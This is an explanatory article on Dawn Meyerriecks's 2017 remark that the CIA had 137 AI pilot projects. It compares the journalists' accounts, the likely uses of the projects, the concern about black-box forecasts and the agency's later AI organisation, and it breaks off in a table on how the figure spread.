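# Dawn Meyerriecks and the CIA's 137 artificial intelligence projects, 2017

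## What Dawn Meyerriecks said in September 2017

On 6 September 2017 Dawn Meyerriecks, then Deputy Director for Science and Technology at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told a conference in Washington that the agency had 137 pilot projects in artificial intelligence (AI). The CIA seems never to have published a list of them, and no programme, transcript or recording of the session appears to be public. The remaining sources are reports by journalists who covered the panel, which agree on the number but differ on some of the surrounding wording.

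### The speaker and her agency

Meyerriecks trained as an electrical engineer and computer scientist and moved between government and the technology industry. The fullest dated record of her career is *Dawn Meyerriecks*, a biography on the website of the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF). She worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and then for nearly ten years at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supplies the US military with networks and computing. She became its chief technology officer and, according to MITRE's *Dawn Meyerriecks*, a later biography, managed a budget of $5 billion and a staff of 8,200. From 2004 to 2006 she ran product technology at the internet company AOL. After three years as a consultant, she became assistant director for acquisition, technology and facilities in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees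 all the US intelligence agencies. She moved to the CIA in June 2013 as second-in-command of its science directorate and took charge of it on 21 October 2015. She had retired by January 2022, when the consultancy OODA (2022) announced that she had joined its advisory board.

The Directorate of Science and Technology builds and runs technical means of collecting intelligence. The CIA listed it as one of the agency's five major components on a web page archived in 2020, *Science & Technology*, and said it also applies new technology to processing and analyzing what the agency collects. Its staff range from software specialists and chemists to costume designers, according to the CIA's *Directorate of Science and Technology*. AI was therefore one of its many interests.

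The CIA's main link to young technology companies is In-Q-Tel, which it set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel, which now calls itself IQT, is an independent not-for-profit company, though journalists usually call it the CIA's venture capital arm. It invests taxpayers' money in start-ups whose products the intelligence agencies could use, and takes a small stake in each company and an observer's seat on the board. It now typically invests $500,000 to $3 million when a company agrees to develop something for government users, and less when it only buys shares. Charlie Greenbacker, who then led its technical work on AI products, told the journalist Patrick Tucker (2017) that its approach was longer-term and more strategic than that of an ordinary venture capitalist, who hopes to make some money and get out. According to Fortune (2025), the fund has helped launch more than 800 companies.

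In 2017, "AI" mostly meant machine learning, in which developers fit software to examples instead of writing each rule by hand. It was commonly used to recognise objects in pictures, turn speech into text and find patterns in large amounts of data. ChatGPT came out five years later. Jeff Herbst, vice president for business development at the chipmaker Nvidia, sat on the same panel as Meyerriecks and said that the use of AI was in its infancy. Defense Daily reported him as saying that developers had gone first for "low-hanging fruit" such as visual recognition and were only starting on data analytics.

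The label was also used loosely. In November 2017 Meyerriecks complained to another audience that far too many vendors oversold their products. The CIA and In-Q-Tel estimated that only one in thirty companies that claimed to do machine learning actually did it, according to The CyberWire's *Challenges for innovators, courtesy of the Intelligence Community* (2017).

### The panel

The Intelligence and National Security Summit is a two-day conference in Washington held by two nonprofit associations, AFCEA International and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA). AFCEA, founded in 1946, brings together people in government and industry, and INSA had more than 160 member organisations in 2017. AFCEA's announcement, *DNI Coats and Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert to Keynote 2017 Intelligence* (2017), listed six plenary and nine breakout sessions on 6 and 7 September, all open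 to the press. More than 1,300 people had attended the year before.

Meyerriecks was thus speaking to contractors, officials and reporters. *It's all cyber, everywhere and all the time* (The CyberWire, 2017) described the event as a public, unclassified forum, so anything she said about the projects had to be suitable for publication. That may be why she gave a total, which reveals little about them.

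Her session seems to have been about how the government buys new technology, with AI as one example. The announcement listed innovation and AI as separate breakout topics. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, covered the innovation session in *Innovation and the Intelligence Community* (2017) and named four speakers: Meyerriecks, Herbst, the venture capitalist Ann Winblad and Scott Petry, the head of the security company Authentic8. Since other reporters also placed Herbst alongside Meyerriecks, this was almost certainly the panel at which she gave the figure of 137. The four agreed that a slow and unpredictable purchasing system was the greatest systemic barrier to getting new technology into the intelligence agencies.

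The CyberWire's reporter named AI as the technology those agencies wanted most but left out the figure of 137, so evidently not everyone in the hall considered it newsworthy. The service listed the summit's main themes as cyber operations, surveillance law, staff recruitment and the state of security clearances, and did not include AI.

### Three reports of one remark

Other reporters did print it. It appears in a news agency story, which Arab News ran on 9 September as *Data-swamped US spy agencies put hopes on artificial intelligence* (2017), and in three reports whose quotations from Meyerriecks overlap. Defense One, a national security news site, published Patrick Tucker's report on the day of the panel. A sister site, Nextgov, ran a copy as *What the CIA's Tech Director Wants from AI*. A month later, FedTech's *Why Intelligence Agencies Are So Interested in AI* (2017) quoted passages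 from Defense One that match the Nextgov copy word for word. Defense Daily, a defence trade publication, ran its own report.

The third account is *Eventually robots will run the CIA, too*, which the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, printed without a byline. *CIA to CAI?*, an essay on the website of the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, cites in its notes a Foreign Policy article by Jenna McLaughlin, "The Robots Will Run the CIA, Too", dated 7 September 2017. The headlines are so similar that McLaughlin very probably wrote the Daily Herald piece and Foreign Policy published it first.

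The reporters appear to have worked from separate notes, because each has material that the others lack. Their versions of the same sentences also differ:

| | Nextgov (Tucker) | Defense Daily | Daily Herald (probably McLaughlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count | 137 pilot projects "directly related to" AI | 137 AI pilots "by current count" | 137 "different" AI pilot projects |
| The black box | an ellipsis | "you can't just put things into the black box and something comes out" | "We can't just feed (information) into a black box" |
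| Advice to leaders | "based on a process that no one understands" | "based on something that nobody understands what happened in the middle" | "when we don't understand what happened in the middle" |
| Whether developers will fix this | "I'm positive will get addressed" | "I'm confident we'll get addressed" | not reported |
| The bear in the woods | "you just have to be faster than the slowest person" | not reported | "I just have to be faster than the slowest person" |

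These quotations look like one stretch of speech that three people took down by ear. Tucker has an ellipsis where Defense Daily mentions the black box, a system whose output people can see but whose way of reaching it they can't follow. Defense Daily's "we'll get addressed" must be a mishearing of "will get addressed". Tucker made a similar slip elsewhere, quoting Meyerriecks as unwilling to think about how "we find them off", surely "fend them off". "What happened in the middle" appears in two accounts and is probably hers. The Daily Herald's sentences are the neatest, so they are the least likely to be verbatim. These differences don't change her point that the agency could not give leaders advice it couldn't explain.

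All three reporters paraphrased Meyerriecks when they gave the number 137. They are unlikely to have all misheard it, and she very likely used the word "pilot" or "pilots", since all three wrote that too. It is less certain how she described the projects' connection to AI. "Directly related to" may be Tucker's own phrase, and it is broader than Defense Daily's "AI pilots". A project to clean up data for later use in machine learning, for example, could be related to AI without containing any.

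The phrase "by current count" suggests that 137 was a running tally, so the number may have been different a few months earlier or later. Tucker also called the projects "experiments", in quotation marks, so the word was presumably Meyerriecks's. It suggests that they were still some way from being tools in daily use. He wrote that they ranged from tagging objects in video to predicting events.

Only Defense Daily reported what she said next about the agency's own staff. The CIA had held its first "community of interest" on AI, a gathering for people from different offices who share a subject, and 100 people from across the agency had come during their lunch hours. Meyerriecks offered this as a sign of how much the topic mattered. It also suggests that the effort was young, at least as a shared one, because the agency had 137 AI pilots but had only now held its first such meeting, and fewer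 people came than there were pilots. Attendance is a poor measure of the workforce, since many who worked on the pilots may have been busy elsewhere, but the detail fits many small trials in scattered offices better than one large programme.

### Her answer on China and Russia

A few days earlier, Vladimir Putin had told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Tucker opened his report with that line. Asked whether the United States was falling behind China and Russia, Meyerriecks replied that she would bet on American innovation and systems engineering "every time". She wanted to move too fast for others to keep up rather than spend her time holding them back. She joked that a person in the woods with a bear need only outrun the slowest of the party. She was clearly confident, though the joke doesn't quite fit technological leadership, since whoever outruns only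 the slowest may still be well behind the leader.

That week, a Russian state news site had celebrated a new supercomputer for a conversational AI project, but the machine was a standard Nvidia server. "We sell those to everyone," Herbst said, according to Tucker.

Meyerriecks was less relaxed than Tucker's and the Daily Herald's accounts suggest. According to The CyberWire, she warned at the innovation session that Americans' assumption of technical leadership was "encoded in our DNA", as well as in their laws and regulations, and that it no longer held. She said the government had to rethink how it invests. Winblad, a venture capitalist, supported her point by saying that in the quarter that had just closed, more venture capital had gone to China than to the United States for the first time. On another panel, Brian Sadler, a US Army research scientist, said that some technology that had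 been proprietary in America ten years earlier was now "mass-produced in China".

She trusted the country's engineers to stay ahead but distrusted purchasing rules that dated from a time when the United States had no serious competitor. Others in the field were less sure that the engineers would stay ahead. Two months later Tucker reported that China was putting even more money into American machine-learning start-ups than the US intelligence agencies were, and that this worried intelligence officials.

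### What the reporters did not learn

No reporter published a list of the projects or a budget for any or all of them. Nobody gave starting dates or an earlier year's count to show whether 137 was an increase. It is also unclear how many of the pilots the CIA had finished or dropped.

There is also no definition of AI from Meyerriecks. Defense Daily printed one, apparently the reporter's own, that includes decision-making, visual and speech recognition, and machine learning. It is too broad to determine whether a given project belonged in the count. Her complaint that November about companies with no real machine learning shows that the CIA applied a stricter test to vendors, but no one reported whether anyone applied it to the agency's own 137 pilots.

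The three reporters also didn't say which parts of the CIA had contributed projects to the total. They all credited the pilots to the agency as a whole, though Meyerriecks ran only one of its directorates. The only comment on results is in Tucker's report, which quotes her as saying "We have that in pockets" about the hoped-for ability to work back from correlations to causes and so foresee something like a North Korean launch.

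## What officials said the projects were for

Reporters linked the 137 projects to only two purposes, tagging objects in video and predicting events, both of which came from Meyerriecks. Other speakers at the summit talked about finding patterns in social media, and the head of a different agency had supplied the best-known figures used to explain why the intelligence agencies wanted automation. None of them described an individual project. It is unknown how the CIA built its systems, although the general methods were public by 2017.

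### Tagging objects in video

Nextgov reported that tagging was meant to let analysts "pay attention to what's important". The news agency story in Arab News described computers tagging "objects or individuals". That is a bigger claim, because following people raises harder technical and legal questions than following trucks. Neither phrase is a direct quotation from Meyerriecks, so it is unclear whether she mentioned people.

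To build a typical tagging system, people first go through thousands of frames from old footage, draw a box around each object of interest, such as a vehicle, and label it. Developers then run the frames through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers until the network's boxes and labels come close to the human ones. On new footage, the network produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the operator sets the minimum score for a tag to count. If the minimum is low, the analyst gets many false tags, and if it is high, the software misses things that matter. The system then lists the moments when a truck, for example, appears, so the analyst can watch those instead of the whole day's video. It will be less reliable for objects, camera angles or weather that the labelled frames did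 not include.

Robert Cardillo, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, had argued for this sort of automation three months earlier. In a speech on 5 June (NGA, *GEOINT 2017 Symposium*, 2017), he said the agency would need eight million analysts to manually examine all the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. He wanted to automate 75% of analysts' tasks to give them more time for the hardest 25%.

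The eight million figure covers images from commercial satellites and assumes that someone would examine all of them, which no agency would attempt. To illustrate the daily load on analysts, he said that a single sensor in one war zone collected as much each day as three seasons of American professional football in high definition. He named video as the area where NGA most needed help and called current practice "extremely costly and extremely inefficient". The agency did have an advantage in its decades of imagery, which analysts had already labelled and developers could use to train a network.

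Cardillo was describing NGA's work, not the CIA's. He told reporters that NGA's video effort was part of a Pentagon task force on algorithms, which had assigned 21 of its tasks to NGA, according to Breaking Defense's *Cardillo*. His speech explains why an intelligence agency would want to tag video automatically, but it is not evidence of how many of the CIA's 137 pilots did so.

By 2018, algorithms were producing three-quarters of NGA's indexed observations, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Destination*, which put the total over the previous year at more than 50 million. This was not the same as automating 75% of analysts' tasks, because a program could log many parked cars without taking over much of an analyst's job.

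### Predicting events

Meyerriecks's other example was forecasting events such as a North Korean launch by working back from correlations to causes. She said the CIA had this "in pockets", presumably meaning that it worked for some kinds of event or some places, but she did not say which.

Finding the correlations is the easier part. Developers compare the dates of past launches with dated records such as traffic near a launch site, warnings to shipping or the amount of talk online. Software searches for measures that tended to change shortly before a launch and combines them to estimate the probability of a launch in the next week or two. If the probability passes a cut-off, the system sends an alert.

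Finding the causes is harder. Fuel trucks may gather before a launch because they are part of the preparations. Radio traffic may rise because a military exercise prompts both the traffic and the launch. If developers test thousands of measures against a few dozen launches, some will match by chance. The trucks should remain a good sign as long as North Korea fuels its missiles that way, but a chance match probably won't predict the next launch.

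A public forecast from the same week illustrates the problem. On 7 September 2017, the day after the panel, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the analytics company Predata warned of an increased chance of a North Korean missile test within 14 days. Their signal had just reached its highest level in 102 days, according to CSIS's *North Korean Missile Tests Possible Before September Ends*. North Korea fired a missile over Japan eight days later. The forecast was right, but it is weak evidence for the method because a careful newspaper reader might have guessed the same. North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb on 3 September, and South Korea's intelligence service had told lawmakers it had detected possible movement of a long-range missile.

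The signal, which draws on online conversation, had spiked on 4 March, two days before an earlier set of launches, according to CSIS's *March Missiles*. Online conversation does not make North Korea fire missiles, so this was a correlation whose cause was still unknown. On 20 March CSIS gave a 34% chance of a launch or nuclear test within a fortnight, and a launch failed two days later. One launch is not enough to show whether 34% was the right figure. Someone would have to collect many such forecasts and see whether about a third came true.

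When events are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct alerts, even if a system catches most of the events. Suppose a record covers 1,010 weeks, with a launch in 10 of them. A system raises an alert in 9 of those 10 weeks, but also in 5% of the 1,000 quiet weeks, which is 50 false alarms. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, or about 15%, are right.

The same system could be advertised as catching 90% of launches and giving the correct answer in 95% of weeks (959 of 1,010), although a system that never raised an alert would be correct in 99% (1,000). The developers would have to cut the false alarms from 50 to 9 for half of the alerts to be right. An alert is still useful because it raises the chance of a launch that week from 1% to 15%. That might justify turning a satellite towards the launch site, but not telling the president that a launch was coming. North Korea was launching far more often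 in 2017 than in this example, so a real system of the same quality would have had a larger share of correct alerts.

Common events are easier to forecast, and the best public evidence concerns protests. EMBERS, a system built by researchers at Virginia Tech and their partners, began forecasting unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies as a group, funded EMBERS, so it was not a CIA project. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reported that at the three-year mark 87% of the system's alerts matched a real event and that it had forecast 79% of events. On average, the alerts came almost ten days before newspapers reported the event.

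Those are good results, and an independent team did the scoring. However, the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, and organisers announce the largest ones in advance because they need people to turn up. North Korea does not advertise its missile tests this way. The matching rules were fairly generous too. In their earlier paper, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues counted an alert as a match if an event followed in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, although they also tried a stricter rule on distance.

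EMBERS also missed some large events for mundane reasons. In March 2015 it failed to predict how fast protests in Brazil would grow, partly because the team had adapted its date-reading software to Portuguese by translating its Spanish rules.

Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, was as guarded as Meyerriecks. In July 2017 he told a conference that there were "entire classes of events that we need to be especially humble about", according to the trade site MeriTalk. He called forecasts of economic events "pitiful" but said that black-market prices for malicious software gave early warning of cyberattacks.

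### Finding patterns in social media

The idea that the projects were for social media comes from two people whom Arab News quoted. Meyerriecks does not name that purpose in any account of her panel. Joseph Gartin, head of the CIA's Kent School, which teaches intelligence analysis, said that searching social media was nothing new but that the "volume and velocity" of the data were. Chris Hurst, chief operating officer of Stabilitas, a contractor to the intelligence agencies, said that AI could "expand the aperture" of a search for small but valuable pieces of information and do a better job wherever there were patterns.

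The story did not connect either man's remarks to the 137 projects. Hurst had a service to sell, but Gartin worked for the CIA, which makes it plausible that some of the pilots dealt with social media. His quoted remarks, however, were about the data, not any project.

Gartin was right that the practice was old. In-Q-Tel had announced a partnership with Visible Technologies, a social media analysis company, in October 2009. Two years later the CIA's Open Source Center was following up to five million tweets a day, according to CBS News' *Is the CIA "following" you on Twitter, Facebook?*.

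EMBERS is again a public example of how software can do this. One of its models kept only tweets with at least three terms from a long list of words, phrases and names connected with unrest. It put the daily counts of those terms into a statistical formula, along with exchange rates and other figures, to estimate the probability of a protest. A fixed list misses new grievances, so another model built its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected tweets that contained them, ranked the other words in those tweets and searched again with the highest-ranked. The list stopped changing after three to five rounds. In Venezuela, this method turned up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.

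When Muthiah and colleagues removed social media from EMBERS's sources, the share of events it predicted fell by 33%. The remaining warnings came earlier on average, because calls to protest often appeared in the traditional media.

Separate evidence suggests that people who bought technology for the intelligence agencies wanted such tools. In 2016 The Intercept obtained a document listing 38 companies that In-Q-Tel had invested in without publicity. Four of them mined social media. Dataminr looked for breaking events in the full stream of tweets, Geofeedia collected posts by location, PATHAR mapped networks of people, and TransVoyant combined many sources to predict events. The document recorded a contract for all but TransVoyant. In-Q-Tel's Silicon Valley laboratory, Lab41, was also testing whether neural networks could classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

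This proves interest and some money, but not that any of the 137 pilots analysed social media. In-Q-Tel serves several agencies, and the published list did not include the customers for the contracts or the dates of the work. An investment can also outlast the trial that came with it, as happened with Dataminr. *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service* (Stewart and Maremont, 2016), in the Wall Street Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that intelligence agencies got Dataminr's service through a pilot programme that In-Q-Tel arranged. When the pilot ended, Twitter, which owned about 5% of Dataminr, refused to let the arrangement continue. *CIA Director Is 'Disappointed' in Twitter and Dataminr* (Wieczner, 2016) reports that John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told a Senate hearing that June that his agency would have to find other ways to get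 the same insight.

At least one social media pilot seems to have existed, but it ended more than a year before Meyerriecks gave her total of 137 projects. The CIA may well have started others to replace it.

### The black box and the punch list

Meyerriecks's main reservation was that the agency could not use a black box to advise leaders, and this matters more for forecasts than for video. If software tags a truck in a video, the analyst can check the frame. This is close to the role for AI that she described in 2018, when she said that it "cues up" for the best analysts the things that will affect their judgments, according to ExecutiveGov. A forecast can't be checked against the event until the outcome is known, so until then its reader can judge it only by the reasons behind it.

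Meyerriecks's standard was the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the US president, which has to link evidence to conclusions, Defense Daily reported. An analyst who expects a launch might write that photographs show fuel trucks at a site, that trucks gathered there before earlier launches and that an informant's report agrees. The president can then ask how reliable the informant is. A neural network trained on the same material might produce only the figure 0.8. That figure comes from a huge number of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason anyone could write down. It would be hard to tell whether the network had responded to the trucks or to a quirk of the old photographs, such as the season.

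Nextgov described the problem a little differently, as convincing leaders to accept intelligence that came partly from a machine. An explanation would help with that too, but a president might distrust a forecast even when the analysts fully understood it.

Sean Roche, the CIA's associate deputy director for digital innovation, had made the same objection two months earlier, saying that in intelligence "you can never be a black box". According to MeriTalk, he wanted officials to be able to reach into a system, explain how it got its answer and be accountable for the result.

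Developers already had partial remedies. EMBERS kept all the data that passed through it, so an analyst could trace a warning back to the model and the messages behind it. This was practical because much of the system worked with keywords, dates and counts. For neural networks, researchers were trying to infer the workings from outside. Scientific American described one method, which was to cut up a picture of a cat and feed in the pieces one at a time. An analyst can use such methods to find out what a forecast is based on, but not to establish that those things cause the event, which Meyerriecks also wanted.

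She also had a "punch list" for developers, a builder's term for the faults to be fixed before the client accepts the job. Accounts differ on what it contained. The Daily Herald described it as a list of AI problems that the CIA wanted private companies to work on, in coordination with In-Q-Tel. Defense Daily said it concerned confidence in assessments. She wanted to know what went into an assessment and what further intelligence would make it firmer. Nextgov printed nearly the same words without mentioning a list. Both descriptions could be accurate if confidence was one item among several, but no reporter printed the list.

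In Defense Daily's version, the system would need to do more than explain its conclusion. For example, a system might put the chance of a launch at 60% based on satellite images. If it could also indicate that radio intercepts would do most to resolve the uncertainty, the agency would know what to collect next. Meyerriecks could use that information directly because she ran the directorate that built the agency's collection tools.

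She expected developers to provide this transparency because customers in healthcare and law needed it too. A doctor has to justify a treatment to a patient, and a lawyer has to support a claim in court. Those markets are much larger than the CIA's, so a company unwilling to redesign a product for the agency alone might do it for them. She described the agency's work with In-Q-Tel as "helping influence the industry" in a way that would also benefit commercial buyers. Herbst, the Nvidia executive beside her, also thought the government and the commercial market had many of the same needs, according to The CyberWire.

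Demand for explainable artificial intelligence extended beyond the CIA, and it lasted. In-Q-Tel published a primer on the subject two years later, as GovFresh's *In-Q-Tel explains explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. A hospital, however, can test a diagnostic program on thousands of patients whose illnesses doctors have already confirmed, so it may accept a good record in place of an explanation. The CIA needs the explanation more because it has far fewer missile launches to test on.

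## Which part of the CIA worked on AI

Officials from two CIA directorates spoke publicly about AI around the time of Meyerriecks's remark. She ran one of them, the Directorate of Science and Technology. The other was the Directorate of Digital Innovation, then nearly two years old. The 137 projects probably came from across the agency, but no published account seems to break the total down by directorate.

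### Five directorates

The CIA had four directorates until 1 October 2015, when it opened a fifth for digital work. This was its first new directorate since the science directorate took shape in 1963. It also opened ten mission centres that day (CIA, 2015). None belongs to a single directorate, and each brings together people from all of them to work on one region, such as Africa, or one problem, such as counterterrorism.

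The CIA describes the duties of the five directorates roughly as follows:

| Directorate | Stated duties |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Analyse information from every kind of source for the president, senior policymakers, operations officers and the military |
| Operations | Secretly collect intelligence from people, and carry out covert action |
| Science and Technology | Use technology to improve and protect operations, collect and report intelligence, and find and exploit adversaries' weaknesses |
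| Digital Innovation | Speed up innovation across the agency with digital and cyber techniques and computing infrastructure |
| Support | Provide everything the agency needs to do its work |

AI fits at least two of these descriptions. A program that tags trucks in video could belong to the science directorate, because it helps process what the agency's sensors collect, or equally to the digital directorate, because it is new software for analysts.

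The digital directorate began mostly as a merger of existing offices. FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) describes three main parts: a centre for open-source intelligence (published material such as news and social media), a centre for cyber threats and operations, and the agency's computing services. The directorate's leaders promised better use of data, but neither FCW nor the CIA's announcement mentioned AI. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) lists AI among the directorate's responsibilities, alongside computing, data, cyber work and open-source intelligence.

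The digital and science directorates overlapped from the start. Some of the cyber units that went into the new digital directorate had grown out of the science directorate. Sean Roche, the digital directorate's second-in-command, had earlier held the same rank in the science directorate, according to The Cipher Brief's short biography *Sean Roche*. The biography also credits him with building the digital directorate's annual budget to more than $3 billion, most of which presumably went on computing and cyber operations, not AI.

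### What the digital officials said

Andrew Hallman, who ran the digital directorate, told a technology conference in October 2016 that the agency could in some instances anticipate social unrest "as near as three to five days out", according to Nextgov's *CIA Can Anticipate Social Unrest 'Three to Five Days' Out*. The CIA calls this kind of forecasting "anticipatory intelligence". Hallman said a unit of his directorate was trying to combine social scientists' knowledge of coups, instability and financial crises over the past six or seven decades with data from sensors and networks around the world.

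He did not explain how the unit combined the two kinds of evidence, but they complement each other. Research on past coups can identify conditions that make a country prone to unrest, such as a weak economy. Because those conditions change slowly, analysts may be able to use them to tell that a country is at risk in the coming year, but not in which week. A sudden shift in prices, travel or online conversation, which change daily, could narrow down the timing.

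Hallman gave no test results with the claim. He did not say which countries the forecasts covered, how many the unit had made or how many had been false alarms. He hedged the claim with "in some instances" and "I think", and Nextgov later clarified its headline, which now ends "in Some Cases". A lead of three to five days is plausible, since EMBERS gave even earlier warnings of protests, but outsiders had scored that system. Hallman's statement could also be true if the unit had made a few lucky forecasts and many wrong ones.

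At a conference in 2017, Roche said that the agency was leaving behind "descriptive analytics", which he thought was "a little bit too much rear-view mirror", MeriTalk reported. He wanted it to move on to predictive and prescriptive analytics. A descriptive system would chart last month's protests, a predictive one would estimate where the next protest will happen, and a prescriptive one might recommend which embassy to warn.

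Roche raised his objection to black boxes while discussing prescriptive systems, where the software comes closest to making the decision. He also saw a benefit in having to understand these systems, arguing that officials who must be able to direct and correct a model will have to become more technically skilled.

Hallman spoke again on 26 October 2017, seven weeks after Meyerriecks's panel. Billy Mitchell, in *AI and machine learning can revolutionize CIA, digital director believes*, quoted him as saying that AI could free officers from "managing the data, feeding models, training the data", which would leave them more time for the thinking he expected people to keep doing. Hallman also hoped for models of "how the world behaves" that would help policymakers change the course of events. The speech was mainly about what AI could do for the agency, and Mitchell reported no project count or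 results.

The closest match to Meyerriecks's description of many small experiments came from Teresa Smetzer, director of Digital Futures, the part of the digital directorate that works with companies and universities on new technology. *CIA's Teresa Smetzer* (Edwards, 2018) reported that in January 2018 she advised agencies adopting AI to "start small", build proofs of concept (trials to see whether an idea works at all), compare several technologies and approaches, and then expand on what they learned. An agency that followed this advice could easily end up with many pilots. However, Smetzer was speaking about government agencies in general, and Edwards did not report how many trials her own office was running.

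### Explaining deep learning to policymakers

Hallman and Meyerriecks gave different impressions of how ready leaders were to trust AI. In his 2016 talk, Hallman discussed deep learning (machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers). He said policymakers had trusted traditional spycraft for decades, but until recently it had been "much harder to convey confidence" in deep learning's results. He thought analysts were now "becoming more proficient in articulating" them. A year later, Meyerriecks saw winning leaders' trust as her biggest challenge, according to Nextgov, and raised her black box objection.

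Hallman and Meyerriecks were both talking about using AI to advise policymakers. Their points differ because Hallman was describing how well analysts present a result, while Meyerriecks was describing how much the software allows them to know.

Suppose an analyst tells a policymaker that a model has flagged a country, that protests followed six of the model's last ten warnings, and that it relies heavily on food prices. The policymaker now has some idea how far to trust the warning, which is the kind of improvement Hallman described. But the analyst still can't explain why the model flagged the country this week and not last week. Meyerriecks wanted the evidence linked to the conclusion, and a track record alone doesn't provide that link.

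The two statements are therefore compatible, although Hallman was more upbeat. He was marking his directorate's first year, when good news was to be expected. He also knew the audience well, having once briefed President George W. Bush, according to Roll Call's *CIA Undergoes Major Reorganization* (2015). Nextgov's reporter wrote that the difficulty had changed since the directorate opened, but did not quote Hallman saying so. Hallman's deputy, Roche, raised the black box objection the following year, so the worry was not limited to the science directorate.

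### Who owned the 137 projects

Meyerriecks could have been counting only her own directorate's projects or those of the whole CIA. The reporters all wrote that "the CIA" had the projects, but this is weak evidence for an agency-wide count, since a journalist might use the agency's name for the work of any part of it.

Defense Daily reported the count of 137 projects in the same sentence as the new staff group on AI, which drew people from throughout the agency. Meyerriecks went on to call AI an "important topic for us", and in that context "us" most likely meant the whole CIA.

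Her examples also suggest that her total included the digital directorate. One was forecasting, and Hallman had said a year earlier that a unit of his directorate was working on it. If she left that directorate out, the science directorate must have had forecasting pilots of its own. That is possible, because her remark that the agency had the ability "in pockets" suggests that several groups were trying. But it would be odd to tell a public audience how much AI work the CIA was doing and leave out the directorate whose job was to spread digital technology.

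On the other hand, officials usually know their own projects best, and the reports of the panel mention no central office that could have compiled a figure for the whole agency. Arab News reported that many of the projects involved developers in Silicon Valley, but this does not help to identify which part of the CIA owned them, because Meyerriecks worked with such companies through In-Q-Tel and Digital Futures worked with them too.

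The 137 projects probably belonged to the whole agency. If so, Meyerriecks was reporting on projects partly outside her control, and her job title does not show that the science directorate ran them.

Many of the projects may also have belonged to more than one part of the CIA. Engineers in the science directorate might write a program, run it on the digital directorate's computers and test it with analysts in a mission centre. All three could reasonably count the project as their own, so their separate totals might add up to more than 137.

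### The Office of Artificial Intelligence

The CIA later gave one official responsibility for AI across the agency. Lakshmi Raman, who joined the CIA in 2002 as a software developer, was its chief AI officer by March 2024, when she appeared on the agency's podcast with Juliane Gallina, then head of the digital directorate (*Spies Supercharged*, 2024). Raman has dated the agency's work on AI and data science to "the teens", when its first data scientist began to use the technology, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. The 137 pilots therefore came early in that work.

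By May 2025 she was director of an Office of Artificial Intelligence. The office had built a central platform for running AI models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). With shared tools like these, a team with a new idea does not have to start from nothing or repeat another team's work.

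Raman gave much the same reason for having a chief AI officer. According to GovCIO Media & Research, she said that without one, AI work could become fragmented and teams could duplicate each other's efforts. A collection of 137 pilots in scattered offices would have run that risk in 2017, though she was not talking about that year.

The office's deputy director, Israel Soong, said the agency still needed to eliminate redundancies among its "hundreds" of AI projects and decide which work should get resources first, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. Defense One (2026) put the previous year's total at more than 300. Soong wanted to turn experimental tools into "reliable capabilities" that staff use every day, a step beyond the pilots that Meyerriecks had described.

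### The 2026 reorganisation

The digital directorate has since lost two of its original main parts. In October 2025 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, made the directorate's Center for Cyber Intelligence a separate mission centre whose leaders report directly to him. The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* revealed the change the following year. The CIA also closed a mission centre that had looked for new technologies useful for gathering intelligence, and gave its work to other offices.

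On 30 June 2026 Ratcliffe announced that the directorate had become the Directorate of Mission Systems. It concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure, and has no offensive cyber or open-source duties, he said in a speech the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He described the cyber centre as the sword and the new directorate as the shield, but did not say who had taken over open-source intelligence.

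He also did not say where in the CIA the Office of Artificial Intelligence belonged. *Organization*, the agency's online guide to its structure, does not list the office, but the guide omits some offices.

Before the reorganisation, the office was most likely part of the digital directorate. AI was one of the directorate's official responsibilities, and Gallina had called it "our North Star" in the CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*. In December 2025 the directorate's futures unit still had an AI strategist, Elizabeth VanderVeen, who co-wrote a paper on spycraft (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*). If the office was in the same directorate, it probably moved to Mission Systems with the data and computing staff.

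The office could also report directly to the agency's leaders. Its job is to "champion, orchestrate, and integrate AI activities across the organization", according to INSA's *Israel Soong*, a biography of the deputy director. It could do that from inside a directorate or from above all five.

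## How news stories and a report to Congress reused the figure

On 12 September 2017, six days after Meyerriecks's panel, a blogger wrote that the CIA would use an "army of 137 AI programs" to track the social media posts of US citizens. No account of the panel records her saying anything like that. The claim had grown over a few days as writers reworked one another's articles. The figure separately reached Congress in a research report, which still gave it in the present tense in November 2020.

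### From pilot projects to tracking "US citizens"

The blogger's version goes back to the news agency story that Arab News ran on 9 September. The agency was Agence France-Presse (AFP), which is bylined on the South China Morning Post's copy, *'Human behaviour is data'*. Three websites then built on the story, directly or at second hand: Futurism in *How the CIA is Using Artificial Intelligence to Collect Social Media Data*, IBTimes UK in *CIA developing AI that could track your social media posts*, and the KoDDoS blog in *CIA Planning to Use AI to Track Social Media Posts* (2017).

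| Version | Count | Description of the projects | Link to social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov (Tucker) | 137 | Pilot projects "directly related to" AI | None |
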